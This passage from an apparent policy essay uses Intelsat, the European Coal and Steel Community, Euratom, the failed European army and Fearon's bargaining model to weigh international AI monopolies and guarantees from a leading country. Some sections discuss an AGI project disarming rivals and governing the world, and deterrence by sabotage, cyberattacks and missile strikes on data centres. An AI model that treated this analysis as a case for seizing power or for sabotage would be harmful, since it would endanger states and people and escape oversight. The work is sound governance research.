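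The United States had hoped to keep more control. Its position paper for the talks, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, proposed retaining COMSAT as manager "at least for the present" and adding an assembly of all members that would be "generally of low key importance".

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 per cent, never below 50.6 | At most 40 per cent, however much it used the system |
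| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Contrary to the aim of a single system | Possible after a set procedure |
| Assembly of all member states | None | One vote per country |

The United States could have refused these terms. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the terms needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding two-thirds of the shares, and the Americans held more than half. The interim treaty had no expiry date, so it would have stayed in force, with COMSAT in charge, for as long as the talks went on.

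The United States accepted the terms anyway, probably for several reasons. It had already made the early decisions it cared about most. Any member could leave on three months' notice after paying what it owed, and the satellites were useless without the ground stations, which the members controlled. European governments were also working on their own satellites. The United States' 1964 promise was credible largely because the other members could hurt Intelsat if it was broken.

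The permanent treaty also let the People's Republic of China, a rival of the United States, join Intelsat. It joined in August 1977, after Taiwan, which had been a member as the Republic of China, withdrew in December 1976. This somewhat supports MacAskill's decision to leave Taiwan out of his founding group, though Washington and Beijing had by then been improving their relations for years.

### How the monopoly ended

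The Soviet Union's own organisation, Intersputnik, did Intelsat little harm. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1968, and its founding agreement, which gave each member one vote, came into force in 1972. Intersputnik stayed small, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic.

Intelsat's near-monopoly on international satellite links lasted for more than a decade and depended heavily on American control of rockets. The 1964 treaty did not expressly forbid members to build their own satellites, but anyone outside the Soviet bloc who wanted to launch a large one needed the United States to launch it. The White House policy in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) let officials refuse satellite technology or launches for any use inconsistent with a single global system.

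France and West Germany ran into this policy with Symphonie, a pair of satellites first designed as a competitor to Intelsat. They could not get a European rocket to work, so NASA launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA required that they serve only experimental and humanitarian purposes. The American launch policy protected Intelsat for some years, but historians generally think it also influenced Europe's decision in 1973 to build its own rocket, Ariane. Ariane first flew in 1979 and in 1983 launched the first satellite of Eutelsat, a European regional system.

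The United States, Intelsat's largest member, then turned against the monopoly. American companies applied to compete with Intelsat in 1983, and President Reagan allowed competition the next year. Intelsat's founders had given its assembly a say over separate systems, but a US law for the fiscal years 1986 and 1987 let the president pursue one without the assembly's recommendation, provided that the secretary of state sent Congress a report explaining why.

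Fibre-optic cables, which first crossed the Atlantic in 1988, took most of the ordinary telephone traffic between rich countries. Intelsat had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it would otherwise have charged far more. Rich members lost interest in subsidizing these lower prices, and after the Cold War the United States no longer needed satellites to win over developing countries. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

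### What carries over to AI

Hadshar and MacAskill conclude from Intelsat that a leader can find it worthwhile to share a strategic technology, that a small group can found a body quickly if it leaves the hard questions for later, and that weighted voting can give the leader primary control and its allies real influence. They do not claim that an international AGI project is desirable. They list differences between satellites and AGI but think none undermines Intelsat as a model.

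The lesson about speed seems sound. The founders left out the United Nations because they expected the Soviet Union to delay talks there and developing countries to demand equal votes. They also started work without waiting for years of argument about the permanent structure to end. AI negotiators could copy all of this, including the nine-month deadline.

The agreement to reduce the leader's influence over time is harder to copy. The United States accepted it because it expected its lead to shrink anyway. Hadshar and MacAskill concede that a country whose dominance in AI was growing might be less willing to do the same. Its allies would also have more reason to doubt such a promise, because a leader that had pulled further ahead could keep the interim terms for good.

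The United States also depended on its allies differently for Intelsat than it would for AI. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that American allies have more leverage now than in 1964, since the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. But a country that had already bought enough chips could train and run its models at home. Ground stations gave Intelsat's members leverage for as long as the system operated. Data centres on the allies' territory would give them similar leverage only if the allies could keep the centres running without the leader's help.

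Military use nearly caused serious trouble even for satellites. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to reserve about half the capacity of COMSAT's planned satellites. European officials called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part on those terms. The United States ended up with a separate defence satellite system, and the permanent treaty kept specialized military services off Intelsat. This separation was possible because an army can launch its own satellites. An AI model that writes good commercial software can also help to break into an enemy's networks, so a common AI project could not hand its military side to another organisation and still keep its monopoly. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest limiting full access to a few trusted founders, which would make sharing easier for the leader but give the other members much less than Intelsat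 gave its members.

Private companies were also easier to deal with in 1962. AT&T had an experimental satellite and a plan, but no commercial system for the government to take away. The act let telephone companies buy shares in COMSAT, and NASA controlled the rockets. Today's AI companies already sell their models to many customers and own most of the chips, so a government would have to offer them far more to cooperate.

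The greatest difference between Intelsat and an AI monopoly founded for safety is their purpose. Intelsat's founders wanted a single system because it would be cheaper, reach more countries and add to American prestige. They stood to lose money and some influence to a competitor, but Intersputnik could exist for decades without endangering anyone. An AI monopoly that governments founded for safety would fail if one outsider built a dangerous system. Stealing a model's weights could be enough to create such an outsider, whereas anyone who stole Early Bird's blueprints would still have needed a rocket. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will share control of a technology for a while, but little evidence that the countries sharing control can keep everyone else from building it.

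## Coal, steel and atomic energy in Europe: pooling industries among former enemies

Intelsat's founders were mostly on good terms, but an AI monopoly that included both the United States and China would have to unite rivals. The closest precedents for that come from Western Europe. Five years after the Second World War, France and West Germany began to put whole industries under common control. Together with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, they tried to pool their coal and steel, their nuclear fuel and their armies, though they never formed the common army.

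### Ruhr coal and a control system that was ending

The Ruhr region of western Germany had the coking coal that French steelworks needed, and its own steelworks had armed Germany in two world wars. After 1945 the occupying powers capped German steel output, and in 1949 they set up an International Ruhr Authority to decide how much of the region's coal and steel Germany had to export. But *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) reports that it was clear by 1949 that the United States planned to create a sovereign West Germany largely free of foreign supervision. The United States wanted German industry to help rebuild Western Europe and strengthen it against the Soviet Union. France expected to lose its hold over the Ruhr and had nothing to replace it.

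Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, suggested replacing the controls on Germany with controls on everyone. Schlie (2020), in *The Schuman plan from today's perspective*, traces the idea to Monnet's wartime thinking about merging Western Europe's heavy industries, and says it also served French economic interests. Monnet and a few colleagues wrote the first draft on 17 April 1950 and went through nine versions in about three weeks, according to *The Schuman Declaration* in CVCE's online archive on European integration. They worked in secret because they wanted the announcement to come as a shock and because Robert Schuman, the foreign minister, still had to win over his own government (CVCE, *The declaration of 9 May 1950*). Schuman announced the plan on the evening of 9 May. The European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950* quotes his hope that pooling would change the destinies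 of regions that had long made munitions and been their victims.

The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, accepted at once. His country was still under occupation and did not yet have a foreign ministry. Both West Germany and France could gain. West Germany would give up control over coal and steel that it did not fully have, and the authority that supervised only Germany would be replaced by one that Germans would help to run. France would give up control that was expiring and get a lasting share in joint control.

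### Six countries and an American push

Britain was then Western Europe's largest producer of coal and steel. France asked every participant to accept the principle of a common authority with binding powers before negotiations started, and in early June 1950 Britain declined. It had just nationalised its mines and was about to nationalise steel. The other six countries began talks on 20 June. With Britain taking part, the authority would probably have been weaker, because Britain preferred cooperation between governments. France could leave Britain out because British steel was not the problem it was trying to solve. Britain joined in 1973 under rules that others had written, which is much what the theory of starting with the most committed states predicts.

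American officials supported the plan from the beginning, and they had unusual power to help it because the United States was one of the countries occupying Germany. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made German steel more valuable, and in September Washington asked its allies to let West Germany rearm. These changes strengthened Germany's bargaining position, and its industrialists hoped to keep their combined mines and steelworks and their joint agency for selling coal. John McCloy, the American high commissioner, insisted on breaking these up, and Adenauer gave way in March 1951. The six countries signed the treaty on 18 April.

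Leucht (2008) describes the treaty as the product of cooperation between American and European policy networks. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) puts more weight on ordinary political bargaining, in which France tried to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. Both accounts seem right, and France would probably have got less without McCloy's involvement.

Ratification took longer than negotiation. The treaty took effect on 23 July 1952, fifteen months after the signing, and the High Authority, the Community's executive, started work in August with Monnet as its president. The *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions* allowed it to begin collecting information as soon as governments had named its members. The common market in coal, iron ore and scrap opened in February 1953, 33 months after Schuman's announcement, and the market in ordinary steel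 followed in May. The Community did not have to build any mines or mills before the first market opened.

### The powers in the treaty

The High Authority had nine members, who served for six years. Governments chose eight of them by agreement, those eight elected the ninth, and no country could have more than two. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, text from CVCE) forbids members to take instructions from any government. It also forbids them to hold any interest in the coal and steel business while in office or for three years afterward.

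The High Authority dealt directly with companies. It could demand information from them, check it, and fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for lying. It could tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent of its value, or more if two-thirds of the ministers agreed, so it did not depend on annual contributions from governments. It lent money for new plant, and it could stop a company from using outside money for a project that relied on forbidden subsidies. Agreements to fix prices or divide up markets were void, and mergers needed its permission.

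Three other bodies limited the High Authority's powers. An Assembly of 78 national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote. A Court of seven judges heard appeals from governments and companies, though it could not usually overrule the High Authority's economic judgments. The third body was a Council with one minister from each country. According to Alter and Steinberg, Monnet had wanted a more independent executive, but the Dutch insisted on the Council.

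Germany had 18 seats in the Assembly, the same as France and Italy, although it had the most people. A High Authority proposal passed in the Council if four of the six ministers supported it, including at least one from France or West Germany, the only countries that produced at least 20 per cent of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the ministers split three to three and the High Authority insisted, the proposal passed when both France and West Germany were in favour. Together, those two could therefore block any proposal or carry one with a single ally, but neither could block one alone.

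When the Council of Ministers was divided, the High Authority had more power in a shortage than in a glut. In a shortage, the ministers had to agree unanimously on how to allocate coal and steel, and if they failed, the High Authority allocated supplies itself. In a glut, the High Authority could limit production only with the Council's consent, so a divided Council usually meant no limits. The drafters expected shortages and worried about them, and they let the High Authority act alone in that case.

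### What the Community did with them

The Community owned no mines or steelworks and had difficulty supervising their owners. Alter and Steinberg point out that no tariffs or quotas remained when the common market opened, so the vote to abolish them was mainly symbolic. The actual obstacles to trade were French price controls and cheap state loans, German tax credits, Italian subsidies, and railway rates that favoured local producers. When the High Authority tried to remove such barriers, governments blocked it.

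The High Authority's attempt to enforce honest prices also went badly. Companies had to publish their prices and keep to them, but in 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not, and decided to tolerate differences of up to 2.5 per cent from the published prices. French and Italian steelmakers challenged this in the Court, which ruled the tolerance illegal. Alter and Steinberg observe that the High Authority was the only party really held to the rules.

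The breakup of the German companies, which McCloy had made a condition of the treaty, did not last either. The effort slackened in 1952 as the occupation that had secured this concession wound down, and it ended by 1958. Meanwhile, France arranged mergers among its own steelmakers.

The High Authority's worst defeat came in 1959, when Europe had more coal than it could sell and world prices were falling. It asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let the Authority set production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were in favour, but West Germany, France and Italy refused. Under the voting rules, the proposal would have failed even if Italy had changed sides, because both large producers, West Germany and France, opposed it. The three opponents agreed to help Belgium but otherwise insisted on dealing with the crisis nationally.

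Scholars have disagreed about the Community's effects almost since it began. In 1958 the political scientist Ernst Haas saw companies and unions organising across borders and concluded that political integration was under way. A year later William Diebold found little evidence that the Community had changed what companies produced or where they sold it, and the historian John Gillingham reached a similar conclusion three decades later. But Gillingham credits the Schuman Plan with ending a contest to dominate heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise the continent.

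Both of Gillingham's judgments can be true, since the Community may have reassured France without controlling much. It is hard to say how much reassurance was necessary, because the original danger shrank by itself. American coking coal became cheap, so French steelmakers no longer depended on the Ruhr, and German companies could not dominate the market.

Governments did use the strongest powers once, in the early 1980s, after failing separately to cope with a collapse in demand for steel. They declared a manifest crisis and accepted compulsory quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg think one reason was that the treaty would expire in 2002, so the new powers could not become permanent. An expiry date might likewise make governments readier to give an AI authority strong powers, though every laboratory would then know when the race could restart.

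### Euratom's legal monopoly

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, came closer to a monopoly in law. The same six countries signed its treaty in March 1957, a few months after the Suez crisis had disrupted their oil supplies. They expected nuclear fuel to be scarce. The treaty's *Chapter 6 Supplies* gives a Supply Agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts for uranium ore, processed uranium and "special fissile materials", such as plutonium and enriched uranium, from inside or outside the Community. Producers must offer the Agency their output before they use, move or store it. If orders exceed supply, the Agency shares out the fuel in proportion to the orders. It may not favour one customer over another because of how they intend to use the material, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions.

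The Community also owns the civilian plutonium and enriched uranium. This ownership is limited, because whoever properly holds the material has an unlimited right to use it up. Euratom's inspectors have wider access to civilian sites than most international inspectors, but they check only that material goes to the use its holder declared, which need not be peaceful. Material that a country is processing for its defence, or keeping at a military site, is exempt from both inspection and common ownership. France had insisted on its freedom to build a nuclear bomb and tested one in February 1960. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so the same treaty rules had quite unequal effects on the two countries.

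Euratom is probably the closest governments have come to the single owner of nuclear material that the Baruch Plan proposed, but it did not cover weapons.

Uranium then turned out to be plentiful. Brush reports in *Permanence of Powers* that the Agency began to let customers inside the Community contract directly with one another, and kept its exclusive right only for foreign supplies. Under the treaty, the Council could confirm the fuel rules after seven years, and otherwise new ones were to replace them. The Council did neither, and France declared that the rules had lapsed at the end of 1964. Its atomic energy commission then bought plutonium from Canada and Italy without going through the Agency. France defended itself partly by arguing that its neighbours' compliance was "purely formal".

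France lost the resulting lawsuit. In *Case 7/71* (1971), the European Court of Justice held that governments had given real powers to a permanent community and could take them back only if the treaty expressly allowed it. Brush thought the ruling important because it protected even a minor agency from governments that had grown tired of it.

The ruling did not bring the industry itself under common control. France had built its own enrichment plant after its partners chose to rely on cheap American fuel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together under a separate treaty. Euratom's research centres lost funding and purpose because each large member preferred its own reactor designs and wanted the contracts for its own companies.

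The Supply Agency has operated since 1 June 1960, according to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Legal basis*. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) records that a German utility asked the Commission that year to make the Agency conclude a contract for 400 tonnes of uranium. The Agency may still refuse contracts, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency*, and the Commission has upheld it in the few appeals so far. The legal monopoly over fuel has lasted for more than sixty years, while the reactors, know-how and weapons have stayed under national control.

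### The army that France proposed and rejected

In October 1950, while diplomats were still negotiating over coal and steel, the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army. The United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe, but France did not want a German army, so under Pleven's plan German units would serve only inside a common force. The six countries signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952, and four of them ratified it. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted, by 319 to 264, to drop the treaty without a full debate.

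| | Proposed | Signed | In force | Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | May 1950 | April 1951 | July 1952 | February 1953 |
| European Defence Community | October 1950 | May 1952 | Never | Never |
| Euratom | June 1955 | March 1957 | January 1958 | June 1960 |

The defence treaty had nearly the same advantages as the coal and steel treaty. It had the same members, American support and a recent French proposal behind it. But many French deputies would not merge France's army with the others, especially while Britain kept its own. The threat from the East also seemed less urgent after Stalin's death and the armistice in Korea. Heavy American pressure seems to have done little good. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had publicly threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the treaty failed. There was also an easier solution. In May 1955 West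 Germany joined NATO with a national army, and no country had to give up its own.

For AI, this failure may be more instructive than the success with steel. The same governments that shared control of heavy industry would not share control of their soldiers, and three years later they exempted weapons from Euratom. If military planners come to see frontier AI as central to national defence, they will see a common developer as much more like the European army Pleven proposed than the steel industry Schuman proposed to pool.

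### What an American-Chinese pool would lack

France could risk German recovery because American troops stayed in Europe and the United States protected both countries. No outside power could reassure the United States and China in the same way. Each could keep part of the common project's equipment on its own territory, or post inspectors in the other's laboratories, but these arrangements would have to hold without a higher authority to enforce them.

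West Germany also wanted readmission as an equal, which only its former enemies could give. China is already sovereign and would gain no status by surrendering part of its AI industry. The nearest equivalent is relief from American chip controls. Beijing would benefit if common rules replaced them, much as Bonn benefited when the Ruhr Authority closed. That concession will lose value as Chinese companies make better chips. France made its offer when its control was about to end, whereas Washington tightened its chip rules as recently as November 2026. An American offer seems more likely once officials think the controls are failing.

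Euratom is a better comparison for AI than the coal and steel community because it dealt with a young industry, whereas coal and steel were old industries whose output inspectors could count in tonnes. Its drafters' expectations about the market proved wrong within a few years. Both communities relied on controlling something their founders expected to be scarce, but which became abundant. An AI authority that relied on controlling advanced chips would make a similar bet. If those chips came to matter less, it might keep its legal rights, as Euratom's Supply Agency did, but lose its hold on the industry.

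Some of the European conditions have rough equivalents. Fear of the Soviet Union helped hold the six together, and fear of losing control of AI could do the same if both governments felt it strongly enough. Equal representation, which mattered a great deal to Adenauer, would appeal to Beijing and be easier for Washington to accept than a merger of laboratories. The High Authority's direct dealings with companies are also worth copying. A joint body could inspect, tax and license the laboratories of both countries without changing who owns them, and governments could decide later whether to combine them. But the founders could not start without the country that was hardest to persuade, as the six started without Britain, because the body would exist largely to restrain the United States and China.

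### A coal and steel model for computing power

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence borrows the Community's institutions to control the computing power behind AI. It builds on mutual assured AI malfunction, the idea that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could give the rival dominance, and would put that threat in a treaty. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most advanced chips into a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres. It would also supervise all AI research that used more than a set amount of computing power, a limit that would fall as training methods improved. Members would use the resulting models for approved purposes, under monitoring, and their shares of computing power would eventually reflect population and need.

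The organisation would have a fast, fairly independent executive like the High Authority, with ministers to check it and a parliament able to dismiss it. It would punish violations by cutting off access first to the best models and finally to computing power. A large minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down computing clusters remotely, and a large enough minority could impose a pause on AI development against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centres with missiles, so the data centres would be located far from cities.

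The proposal compares the power to pause with the Council's power over the High Authority, but the two differ in who can use them and, even more, in their effects. In the Council, two of the six countries could block a measure only if they were France and West Germany, whereas under a 30 per cent rule any two of six could act. When the Council refused the High Authority's request in 1959, mines went on working as before, but a minority with the power to pause could stop everyone's work. That power suits a body whose main duty is to halt when something looks dangerous, though it would also tempt a few members to use it as leverage in an unrelated quarrel.

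Physical control is the proposal's main improvement on its model. Governments ignored the High Authority's orders with few consequences because they and their companies held the coal and the steel. A country would find it harder to ignore an organisation that held the chips and could disable them. But as in MacAskill's plan, the host country might disconnect the switches that disable the chips. The plan then falls back on missile strikes, possibly against a nuclear power.

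It would also be founded in a very different way from Schuman's. France, Britain and other willing states would start a coalition open to everyone and strengthen their nuclear forces. They would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, which AI developments they would treat as threats. Their responses would escalate from trade restrictions through cyberattacks and sabotage to strikes. These warnings are meant to convince the public in the United States and China that cooperation is safer. The proposal acknowledges uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm.

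The author answers the objection that cooperation would take a decade by citing the quick founding of the Coal and Steel Community, and argues that states facing an existential threat could move even faster. But the same states spent almost four years on the defence treaty without success. The country applying pressure in the 1950s was also much stronger than the countries it pressed, whereas this plan would require European governments to put similar pressure on two countries stronger than themselves.

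## A bargain struck by a country with a decisive lead

In the last of the four routes, a country with a large enough lead in AI could disarm its rivals but offers them a share in control and benefits if they give up frontier AI. Unlike the six countries that pooled their coal and steel, which needed one another's consent, such a country might not need anyone's.

A government that opens its national project to partners usually wants something from them, and they can refuse and carry on by themselves. A country with a decisive lead could stop other countries' programmes by force, so they may not really be able to refuse. This should make a deal quicker to sign, but the other countries would have much less reason to trust it.

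### What makes a lead decisive

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive lead in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "decisive strategic advantage". He thought a project might gain one if its AI improved so fast that a head start of weeks or months became an enormous gap in ability.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a war but might lose some of its cities, while a country with an overwhelming advantage would win with almost no losses. A leading country that could still lose cities would have a strong reason to negotiate.

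*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how a decisive lead could give an AI project the power of a government. By default, the project's governing board would decide what rules the first AGI follows, and would then also control the systems that the AGI helped to build. After a large intelligence explosion, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then govern the world in practice, and other countries would keep only the power it chose to leave them.

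MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to gain a decisive lead, because its own government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking parts until they got the model weights. A consortium would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

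They nevertheless prefer a consortium of democracies, because it would be harder to turn into a dictatorship. Suppose each leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to seize power. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the four leaders' ambitions are independent, and a commenter on their essay warned about failures that happen together. A 5 per cent chance of a war or political movement that corrupted all four governments at once would raise the risk to at least 5 per cent, about thirty times as high.

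### Why the strong might bind themselves and the weak might sign

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry examined what the winners did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. In Roland's (2003) summary, victors can seek stability through a balance of power, through their own dominance, or through a "constitutional" order in which institutions limit how the strongest country can use its power. Ikenberry prefers the constitutional order, which he describes as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

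A victor has two main reasons to accept such limits. It expects to be weaker one day and wants rules that will still protect it then, and leading countries with their consent is easier than coercing them. Weaker countries cooperate because the institutions also restrain the leader. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at making these bargains, since foreigners can see how they reach decisions and try to influence the outcome.

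Ikenberry's best evidence is the American alliances, which many theorists expected to decline once the Soviet threat had gone. They did not, and *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* attributes this to the binding effect of the institutions. The Iraq War is evidence of the institutions' limits, because the United States invaded in 2003 without the authorisation of the UN Security Council. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019) discusses that war and the rise of China as tests of his argument.

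AI could remove both of the victor's reasons. A country whose AI was speeding up its own improvement might expect its lead to grow, and it might need few foreign workers, soldiers or customers. Ikenberry's theory therefore applies best while the leader is still unsure that it will win.

Weaker countries might sign anyway, because a dominant country would have a great deal of what Lloyd Gruber calls "go-it-alone power". One of Gruber's cases is Mexico, which had long avoided free trade with the United States. After the United States and Canada signed their own agreement in 1988, Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada, and it joined both in the North American Free Trade Agreement.

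Suppose a country values the present situation at 5, joining an AI monopoly at 2 and staying outside it at 1. Once the monopoly exists, the country joins, although it would have been better off if nobody had founded it. A country with a decisive lead could make staying outside as bad as it liked for other countries, so it could get them to sign even very harsh terms.

### Fearon's bargaining model

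The political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things of value, so there should always be a peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting.

Let the whole stake be worth 1. The leader wins a war with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and each side loses *c* by fighting. War is then worth *p* − *c* to the leader and 1 − *p* − *c* to the rival. Suppose *p* is 0.8 today and will soon rise to 0.99, and *c* is 0.1.

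| | Leader's chance of winning | Value of war to the leader | Value of war to the rival | Rival's share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Later | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 0 to 0.11 |

Today the rival would accept any share of at least 0.1, and the leader would rather concede a share of up to 0.3 than fight. Once the leader's chance of winning has risen to 0.99, it can demand everything, because resisting would leave the rival even worse off. The rival expects this, so it prefers to fight now, for an expected payoff of 0.1, unless something guarantees it at least that much later.

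Both sides would gain from a lasting deal that gave the rival 0.2, since the leader would get 0.8 instead of the 0.7 it expects from war. The deal fails because the leader cannot credibly promise to keep it, which is known as the commitment problem. Fearon points out that the weakening state fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, and need not fear a future attack.

The leader could try to compensate the rival in advance, but it might not have enough time. Suppose the shift comes in a year, and the rival values each year 5 per cent less than the one before. Even if the leader gave the rival the entire stake for that first year, the offer would be worth only 0.05 of the whole future, less than the 0.1 the rival expects from fighting. If the shift took three years, the entire stake for those years would be worth 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, and the rival would accept. A slower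 rise in AI capabilities therefore makes war easier to avoid.

Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism lies behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and conflicts over things that affect later bargaining power. An AI monopoly would directly affect later bargaining power. A rival that closed its laboratories under an agreement would weaken itself and speed up the shift in power that it feared.

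Secrecy can also prevent a deal. If the rival thought its chance of winning was above 40 per cent, it would demand more than 0.3, and the leader would refuse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellites can show how many data centres a country has but reveal little about what its AI can do. A rival might also doubt that any country will gain a decisive lead, and so see no reason to give up its programme in return for protection against one. Delaney reports that doubts about whether today's methods will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

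Nuclear weapons could improve the rival's position. If retaliation raised the leader's losses from fighting to 0.5, war would be worth only 0.49 to the leader even with a 0.99 chance of winning, and the rival might hold out for as much as 0.51. The model's bleak result depends on the leader being able to win with small losses.

### Guarantees that could bind a leader

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two main difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The people in charge can also change, or come to want different things once they have power.

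The United States could not prove that it was peaceful just by spending a great deal of money. An aggressive government would gladly spend as much, because it would gain even more from being left alone until it was ready. A guarantee works better if it penalizes breaking the promise. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain, so a leader that could later take back a share worth 0.1 of the stake would have to risk losing at least 0.1. If AI made the stake ten times larger, a deposit of that size would be worth only 0.01 of it.

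The table rates the main options by how well they would hold against a country that already had a decisive lead. The ratings are rough, and the option in the last row is not on Patell and Guest's list.

| Guarantee | How it restrains the leader | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge or treaty | Breaking it damages the leader's reputation | A dominant country may not care | Weak |
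| Officials with a record of restraint | They are less likely to order an attack | They can change their minds or lose their jobs | Weak |
| A law requiring Congress to approve first strikes and covert action | It adds delay and scrutiny | The president may call an operation too short or too secret to count | Weak |
| AI trained to refuse to help subjugate other countries | The leader's own tools would not cooperate | Whoever holds the weights can retrain the model or build another in secret | Weak today |
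| The leader's chips on foreign soil | The host can destroy them after an attack | The leader may have enough chips elsewhere | Moderate |
| Weapons that work only in response to an attack | The leader cannot strike first with them | Outsiders would have to check the whole arsenal, and somebody might fool the sensors | Strong, but nobody can build it yet |
| Automatic shutdown of vital systems after a first strike | Punishment needs no further decision | False alarms, or new systems without the mechanism | Strong, but nobody can build it yet |
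| The rival keeps its nuclear weapons | The leader's cities remain at risk | AI might find a way to disable them | Strongest today |

Storing chips abroad seems the most practical of the new ideas. The leader could keep using them remotely, but if it attacked another country, it would have to attack the host at the same time to avoid losing them. The idea resembles the kill switches and divided model weights in MacAskill's plan, and the host would likewise have to be able to hold out against the leader.

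Automatic punishment has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious violation, and the earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing the agreement, and nobody has tested anything similar on a superpower.

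None of these guarantees would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would become dominant and abuse its position. Patell and Guest argue that real governments would be much less certain, so partial guarantees might be enough. Suppose that, in their model, a deal is worth 0.2 to the rival if the leader keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't. The rival prefers the deal to war as long as it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one half. Betrayal requires that a decisive lead is possible, that this leader gets one and that it chooses to exploit it. If each of these has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of betrayal is about 34 per cent, so the rival would prefer the deal.

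### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. It did not impose a settlement on the Soviet Union, and Moscow rejected the one it proposed, the Baruch Plan. The American lead was probably not decisive, so this is limited evidence against the route. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

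The US nuclear monopoly also gave Washington little control over Soviet behaviour. Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, and the Western allies responded by flying in supplies.

In Fearon's model, the United States was the declining side, because its monopoly would end when the Soviet Union built a bomb, so it should have been tempted to attack first. Some people did propose coercion, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. American leaders rejected a preventive war, partly because they expected it to be long and costly and partly because they thought it was morally wrong. Fearon's model can account for the cost but leaves out the moral objection, which might also restrain a country that led in AI.

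### The United Nations and Bretton Woods

The United States had more success with institutions that it designed during the Second World War, before it tested the bomb. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, which they call rough and tentative, Van der Merwe and Hadshar find that the Americans and British did most of the work before other countries arrived. The State Department began planning in 1939. A subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and by the end of 1943 the American draft included a small council where the great powers had a veto, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court.

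The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed most of the text of the UN Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944. When fifty countries met in San Francisco the next year, these four could veto other countries' amendments. Many smaller states disliked the permanent members' veto in the Security Council, but the American senator Tom Connally told them that they could defeat it only by destroying the Charter, and tore up a copy. The smaller states signed despite their objections, much as Gruber would predict.

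The UN Charter supports Ikenberry's argument less clearly, because it hardly restrained the strongest countries. Congress would not have accepted it without an American veto, and the Soviet Union then had to have one too. Governments also planned a UN military force, but the committee meant to direct it had stopped functioning by 1948.

The financial institutions founded at Bretton Woods in July 1944 are a better example of a leader binding itself. The British economist John Maynard Keynes proposed an international clearing bank with its own currency, which could have required the United States to lend huge sums to countries in deficit. Harry Dexter White's American plan limited what the United States would have to provide. White's plan largely won, and the United States received about 28 per cent of the planned votes in the new International Monetary Fund. Britain accepted partly because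 it needed American money.

In return, the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at 35 dollars an ounce. No other country could enforce this promise, and President Nixon ended it in August 1971, after 27 years, because foreign governments held far more dollars than the United States had gold to cover. The Soviet Union took part in the conference but never joined the Fund. It could manage without membership, as could a large country with its own AI industry.

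### Access in exchange for restraint

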